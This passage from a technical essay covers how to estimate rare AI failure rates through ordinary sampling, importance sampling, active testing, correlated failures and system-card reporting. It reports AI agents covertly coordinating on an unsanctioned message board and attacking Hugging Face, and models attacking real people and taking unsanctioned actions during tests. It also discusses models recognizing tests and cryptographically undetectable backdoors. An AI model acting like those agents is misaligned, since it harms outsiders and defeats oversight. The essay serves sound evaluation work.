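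A model's suspicion that a situation is simulated is not a good reason to dismiss its failures, though. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Anthropic edited the record of its own incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, and Mythos 5 kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. A clean record deserves less weight if the model suspected that it was being tested.

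### Triggers that no test can find

A model can also contain a trigger that testers cannot feasibly discover. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) for the case where a dishonest trainer hides a backdoor in a model before handing it over.

The first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model checks whether fine details of the input form a valid signature for the rest of it. If they do, the model gives whatever output the trainer chose; otherwise, it gives the same output as an honest model. The trainer can add a signature to almost any input by altering it slightly, but a tester without the key can't feasibly find any input on which the two models differ. The proof assumes that nobody can forge signatures, as does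 much of internet security.

A tester who could read the altered model's code might notice the signature check. The second construction removes that clue, but it works only for a simple kind of network in which the first layer is random and training adjusts only the later weights. The trainer draws that layer's random numbers from a subtly different distribution. Even a tester with the full network and its training data could not tell the two distributions apart without solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve.

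The failure rate of such a model on ordinary inputs is negligible, so a measured rate of zero would be correct. But it would give no assurance against the trainer, who can make the model fail on demand. Testing the finished model can't provide that assurance, so a buyer who doesn't trust the trainer needs evidence about how the training was done.

The theorem shows that someone can plant an undetectable trigger on purpose, but it is a poor guide to whether one is likely to appear by accident in ordinary training. No one chooses a secret key in such training, and there is no evident reason for it to produce a signature check by chance. The second proof also does not cover large language models, whose training adjusts every layer.

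Accidental triggers should usually be easier to find than signatures. A secret phrase of five random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 3 × 10²³ possibilities, far too many to guess. But three of the five tokens might already make the failure slightly more likely, which would help guide an adversarial search, whereas a signature with one wrong digit has no effect.

### Failures with a shared cause

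Margins of error for ordinary sampling assume that trials are independent. In July 2026, a test at OpenAI violated that assumption. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of AI agents to work independently on a very hard cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of these then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt (2026), who publishes with Redwood Research, METR's partner in the investigation, describes the attack as an offshoot of the message board.

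Suppose there were 20,000 agents in all. Treating the 700 attackers as independent failures gives a failure rate of 3.5%, with a 95% interval of about 3.2% to 3.8%. That interval is far too narrow because the agents on the board shared a cause, so in some respects the test produced one failure with 700 participants. If OpenAI ran the test again, there might be no attackers if no agent set up a board, or thousands if the board spread further.

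A shared cause can make failures cluster without changing their average rate. Take two services that each handle a million requests a day with an average failure rate of 10⁻⁶. In the first, failures are independent. In the second, all failures come from a faulty update that arrives on one day in a thousand and causes about 1,000 failures that day.

| | Independent failures | Failures from a shared cause |
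|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days without a failure | 37% | 99.9% |
| Failures on a typical worst day in 1,000 | 5 or 6 | about 1,000 |
| Chance that a 30-day test sees no failures | about 1 in 10 trillion | 97% |

Clustered failures can do more harm than the same number of separate failures. For example, a support team that can restore one customer's database a day couldn't keep up if a thousand needed restoring at once.

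They also mislead the tester. After 30 days and 30 million clean responses, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the true value. Survey statisticians handle this by adjusting the sample size:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of responses, m is the number in each group that shares a cause, and ρ is the correlation between two responses in the same group. In the example, m is a million, so even though ρ is only about 0.001, the 30 million responses give about as much information as 30,000 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴, which is now above the true value.

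Estimating ρ is difficult. A tester can compare how much failure counts vary from day to day with how much they would vary by chance, but if 30 days pass without a failure, there is no variation to measure. The tester then has to identify what the trials have in common, such as a software version, a tool, a prompt template or a channel through which agents can communicate, and repeat the test with those things changed. If every response in the test came from one software version, the tester cannot learn how often updates go wrong by collecting a million more responses from that version.

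## How should an evaluator divide a limited testing budget?

The right split depends on what the evaluator needs to claim, because no single sample supports every kind of claim. Adaptive items require the least testing to rank assistants or track successive versions. Putting an upper bound on the failure rate requires ordinary samples. Adversarial search finds examples of failures, and importance sampling measures how often a specific failure occurs.

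These methods overlap a little. An evaluator can choose requests unevenly and still estimate an overall failure rate, as long as the calculation corrects for the uneven selection. Statisticians worked out how to do this long before large language models existed.

### Active risk estimation

Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues (2010), in *Active Risk Estimation*, asked how to measure a classifier's error rate, such as a spam filter's, when a person has to label every test case. They draw cases from a distribution q that favours likely mistakes, then correct back to the normal distribution p:

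R̂ = Σ w(xᵢ)ℓᵢ / Σ w(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

Here ℓ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the sum of the weights introduces a small bias, which vanishes faster than the random error as the sample grows. For a large sample, the most accurate choice of q is

q*(x) ∝ p(x) × √((1 − 2R)Q(x) + R²)

where Q(x) is the chance of a mistake on case x and R is the overall error rate. When R is small, this is close to the square-root rule that Uesato and colleagues used for simulated agents. The R² term gives even an apparently safe case some chance of selection.

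The formula contains Q(x) for every case and R, the number the tester is trying to estimate, so the tester has to guess where the mistakes lie. Sawade and colleagues based the guess on the classifier's own confidence. For a spam filter with a 2.45% error rate, 70 emails chosen this way gave about as accurate an estimate as 200 random ones. But ordinary sampling did better for a cruder classifier that made some of its mistakes with extreme confidence, because the method rarely picked those cases. *Active Testing* (2021) argues for basing the guess on a separate model instead.

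Suppose an evaluator flags 1% of an office assistant's requests as risky, guesses a query risk of 1% for those and practically zero for the rest, and draws 10,000 requests. The formula allocates about 9,100 of these to flagged requests and 900 to the rest. But suppose the unflagged requests actually have a query risk of 10⁻⁴, so they account for half of the total failure rate. The 900 sampled have only a 9% chance of producing a failure, so the evaluator will usually report about half the true rate. If one of them fails, that failure has a weight of 11 and makes the estimate about six times too high.

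The usual protection is a defensive mixture, which draws part of the sample from the ordinary distribution of requests. If half the sample comes from that distribution, about 5,400 requests will be unflagged, the chance of seeing at least one failure among them rises to 42%, and no weight can exceed 2. However, the standard error for the flagged requests rises by about 40%.

Sawade and colleagues did not include this safeguard, but later work does. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) mix a small uniform share into the sampling distribution so that every remaining case can still be selected. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) derives an error limit for continuous quantities that can help evaluators choose the share of ordinary samples. As that share grows, one part of the limit shrinks and the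 other increases. The first part is larger when the learned distribution is less accurate, so an evaluator who distrusts that distribution should take more ordinary samples.

Uesato and colleagues also suggest replacing the square root of the predicted risk with another power. If two requests are equally common but one seems 10,000 times as dangerous, the square root makes it 100 times as likely to enter the sample, while the fourth root makes it only ten times as likely. A power of zero gives ordinary sampling.

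### Choosing test cases for language models

In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used a smaller language model to predict where a larger one would do badly on text classification. This typically cut the estimation error by 25% to 50%. They also devised a way to estimate this error from a single run, but its nominal 95% intervals contained the true error only 88% of the time.

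Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, adapted the same approach to written answers, but it did worse than random sampling. The smaller model was often confident on questions where the larger one was not, and the few such questions in the sample had very large weights. They instead sorted the questions into five groups by how much the smaller model's answers varied, then sampled at random within each group. A constant in their formula keeps every group in the sample and prevents any group's sampling rate from being more than five thirds of another's. This cautious version saved an average of 22.9% of the labels.

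Savings of that size would hardly matter for one-in-a-million failures. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, achieved larger savings on maths word problems whose names and numbers can be changed, because the failures clustered around particular values. In one problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. Their method learns which values cause failures and samples them more often, but still draws 10% to 50% of its final sample in the ordinary way. It reduced the number of model runs by a factor of between 1 (no saving) and 156.

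The 156-fold saving came from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, scored by majority vote over 16 answers. With four answers, the same problem gave almost no saving. Voting removes chance mistakes and leaves the ones that a particular input causes nearly every time, so the method suits failures triggered by rare inputs better than failures that are rare responses to an input. The published savings are also best cases, because Kim and colleagues picked the most efficient settings afterwards from those whose intervals had proved reliable against a known failure rate. An evaluator can't do that when the rate is unknown.

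### A plan for 100,000 responses

Suppose an evaluator can collect 100,000 responses from the office assistant and has access to its weights. Spagliardi and colleagues estimate that one full pass over modern safety benchmark suites takes about that many responses, so it could use up the whole budget. Here is one way to divide the budget.

| Part | Responses | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive items | 2,000 | One version is safer than another by the benchmark's scoring |
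| Ordinary samples | 60,000 | With no failures, the failure rate is below 5 × 10⁻⁵ (95% confidence) |
| Adversarial search | 20,000 | The assistant can fail in these ways |
| Importance sampling | 18,000 (500 on each of the 36 worst requests) | The query risk of this request is about 10⁻⁴ |

The 2,000 adaptive responses would cover 25 items from each of eight benchmarks for ten versions of the assistant. They support a ranking but don't measure how often customers lose data. If only two versions matter, the evaluator can choose cases specifically to compare them, using the method described in *Active Comparison of Prediction Models* by Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer.

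Each of the 60,000 ordinary samples should be a single response to a separate request from real use. If none fails, the rule of three gives the upper limit shown in the table, which is one failure in 20,000 responses. One confirmed failure would raise the limit to about 8 × 10⁻⁵. Even if no sample fails, a system handling a million requests a day could still fail up to 50 times a day at that first limit.

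Ten responses to each of 6,000 requests would be a poor substitute. If the assistant always fails on some rare kind of request, repeating the others adds nothing, and the limit is 5 × 10⁻⁴. Repeats can, however, reveal prompts on which a model fails only occasionally, as Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) show in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*. They gave 5,694 harmful prompts to Qwen 2.5 7B, first five times each and then 150 times each. The measured failure rate rose only from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 771 to 1,554. Repeats can also make a score on a fixed benchmark more precise. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to divide 1,100 outputs between coding tasks and repeated runs that narrowed the confidence interval by a median of 30.6%.

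A failure among the 20,000 search responses would prove that failure is possible, but finding none would not put an upper limit on the failure rate. The search could start with prompts that resemble known failures. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a predictor on the five-response results and used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. The top tenth contained 25% of the prompts that failed in the longer test, or 19% for a second model, Gemma 3n E4B. Their automated judge agreed with a person on only 80% of 200 responses, so some of these failures may be false alarms.

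The evaluator uses the last 18,000 responses to measure the 36 worst requests found, with 500 responses for each. The figure of 500 follows Angell and colleagues. Ordinary sampling would need 10 to 20 times as many, or 180,000 to 360,000 responses in total, which is well over the whole budget. The responses for tuning the less safe variant would have to come out of the search allowance. An evaluator without access to the weights could only repeat each request 500 times, and seeing no failures would show only that the request's query risk is below 0.6%.

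With 36 95% intervals, about two will miss the true value on average. To have 95% confidence that all of them contain their true values, the evaluator should widen each interval to a confidence level of about 99.9%.

To calculate how much the query risks add to the overall failure rate, the evaluator must also know how common the requests are. Suppose the 36 requests represent 0.1% of real use and have an average query risk of 2 × 10⁻⁴. They then add 2 × 10⁻⁷ to the failure rate. The ordinary samples show only that the total rate is below 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 250 times the known contribution, and the evaluator can't tell from the test where in that range the true rate lies.

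### Changing the split

A chatbot and an agent with irreversible powers call for different splits. These are illustrative judgements, not the output of a formula.

| Part | Office assistant | Chatbot | Agent with irreversible powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive items | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary samples | 60,000 | 48,000 | 30,000 |
| Adversarial search | 20,000 | 10,000 | 65,000 |
| Importance sampling | 18,000 | 40,000 | 4,000 |

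A chatbot's answers are short, which suits importance sampling, and small changes in wording can alter the risk enormously. Moving 12,000 responses from ordinary sampling and 10,000 from search to importance sampling lets the evaluator measure 80 requests instead of 36. The smaller ordinary sample raises the limit only from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to about 6 × 10⁻⁵. If the chatbot could help someone build a weapon, the evaluator should return the 10,000 responses to search, because attackers will look for the worst wording.

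For the agent, weighting the budget by severity favours testing irreversible actions, and one verified deletion is enough to justify removing a permission, so search should get most of the budget. Ordinary sampling also provides weaker evidence than it appears to in the table. If each task takes 20 responses, 30,000 responses cover only 1,500 complete tasks, and finding no failures puts the failure rate below 0.2% per task. That bound is far too weak to justify letting an agent delete backups without approval.

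Importance sampling works badly over a long task, but the evaluator could pause the agent just before a risky decision and measure the chance that its next command is destructive. The 4,000 responses would cover eight such decisions. Each result assumes the agent has reached that decision, so the evaluator would still need to know how often it does.

The search should run on copies of the real systems, because even a few dozen runs on the real ones can be enough both to reveal a problem and to cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which UK AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. This suggests a failure rate between 10% and 36% in that test, if the runs are treated as independent trials.

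### Keeping search data out of the estimate

Suppose the 20,000 search responses contain 12 failures and the 60,000 ordinary samples contain none. Pooling them gives a failure rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, three times the upper limit of 5 × 10⁻⁵ from the ordinary samples alone. If the search had found nothing, pooling would have lowered that limit to 3.75 × 10⁻⁵ without justification, since the attackers may have been looking in the wrong place. In an adaptive search, the chance of finding a failure also changes as earlier results guide later attempts.

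The 500 responses to each of the 36 worst requests also have to be new, because some requests made the list partly by luck. Broadwater and Broadwater likewise kept the 150-response results out of the predictor's training, because those were the results it was supposed to forecast.

Ordinary samples can lose their independence too. If the developer fixes every failure in the 60,000 responses and reruns the same requests, a clean result may show only that the fixes worked on those requests, so the evaluator needs a fresh sample to test the new version.

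An evaluator can reuse search data if the estimator accounts for how the search chose each input. Kim and colleagues do this by weighting each input according to the distribution they were using when they drew it. This works because their program assigns an explicit probability to every choice. The same weighting can't be applied to inputs that human attackers devise, because the probability of an attacker choosing a given input is unknown.

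Smaller adjustments can also introduce bias. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues use a cheap predictor to reduce the random error in an estimate based on expensive labels. The estimate is unbiased if they fix the strength of the correction in advance, but tuning it on the same labels introduces a bias that shrinks as the number of labels grows.

### What recent system cards could detect

Developers publish their pre-release tests in documents called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which a monitor raised roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour by Astra as by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If the tasks were independent and the monitor missed nothing, a failure with a rate of one in 18,000 would have about a 95% chance of appearing, and a one-in-a-million failure about a 5% chance. The halving is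 stronger evidence of a real difference if there were many flags, because a fall from ten to five could easily be luck but a fall from 200 to 100 could not.

Astra also withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, so about one attack in 480 succeeded. It scored 99.99% against direct attempts to override its instructions. If that is a simple share of attempts, there were at least 6,700 attempts, because a single failure in fewer would round to a lower score. These results come from deliberate attacks, so they are not failure rates in ordinary use. OpenAI gives 95% intervals for its fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's refusals) and warns that error rates on its hardest prompts do not represent normal traffic. A later revision adds that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

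Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 summarizes several results in words. The rate of harmless responses to single prompts was "slightly lower" than for Opus 5, and the difference in election integrity was within the margin of error. A reader can't work out the smallest failure rate such a test could detect without knowing how many prompts and repeats it used.

A percentage reported without its sample size has the same limitation. According to cheema, awareness of a test shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. With 100 transcripts per model, that gap would be about one standard error and could be chance, but with 1,000 it would be more than three standard errors.

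Developers base their safety cases on more than these counts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats reversible and irreversible threats separately and includes arguments from experience with earlier models. Such prior evidence may be reasonable, but a reader should be able to see how much of the conclusion comes from it and how much from the test.

### What to report

A report of a rare-failure test should give readers enough to recalculate its main claim:

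- the definition of a failure, its severity, and the smallest failure rate that had a 95% chance of appearing
- the model version, its tools and instructions, the sampling settings, and which safeguards were on
- where the requests came from, and which known situations they leave out
- the number of separate requests, the responses to each, what counts as one trial, and any cause that trials share
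- the number of failures, even if it is zero, with an interval and the method behind it
- the judge's false-alarm and miss rates, and how many flagged responses people checked
- for adaptive items, how many models the researchers used to fit them and how well the short test matched the full one
- for a search, the number of attempts, the attackers' methods and access, and when they stopped
- for importance sampling, the proposal, the share of ordinary samples, the largest weights, and the kinds of failure seen
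- signs that the model recognized the test
- which decisions the evaluator made before seeing the results, and whether any data served for both search and estimation
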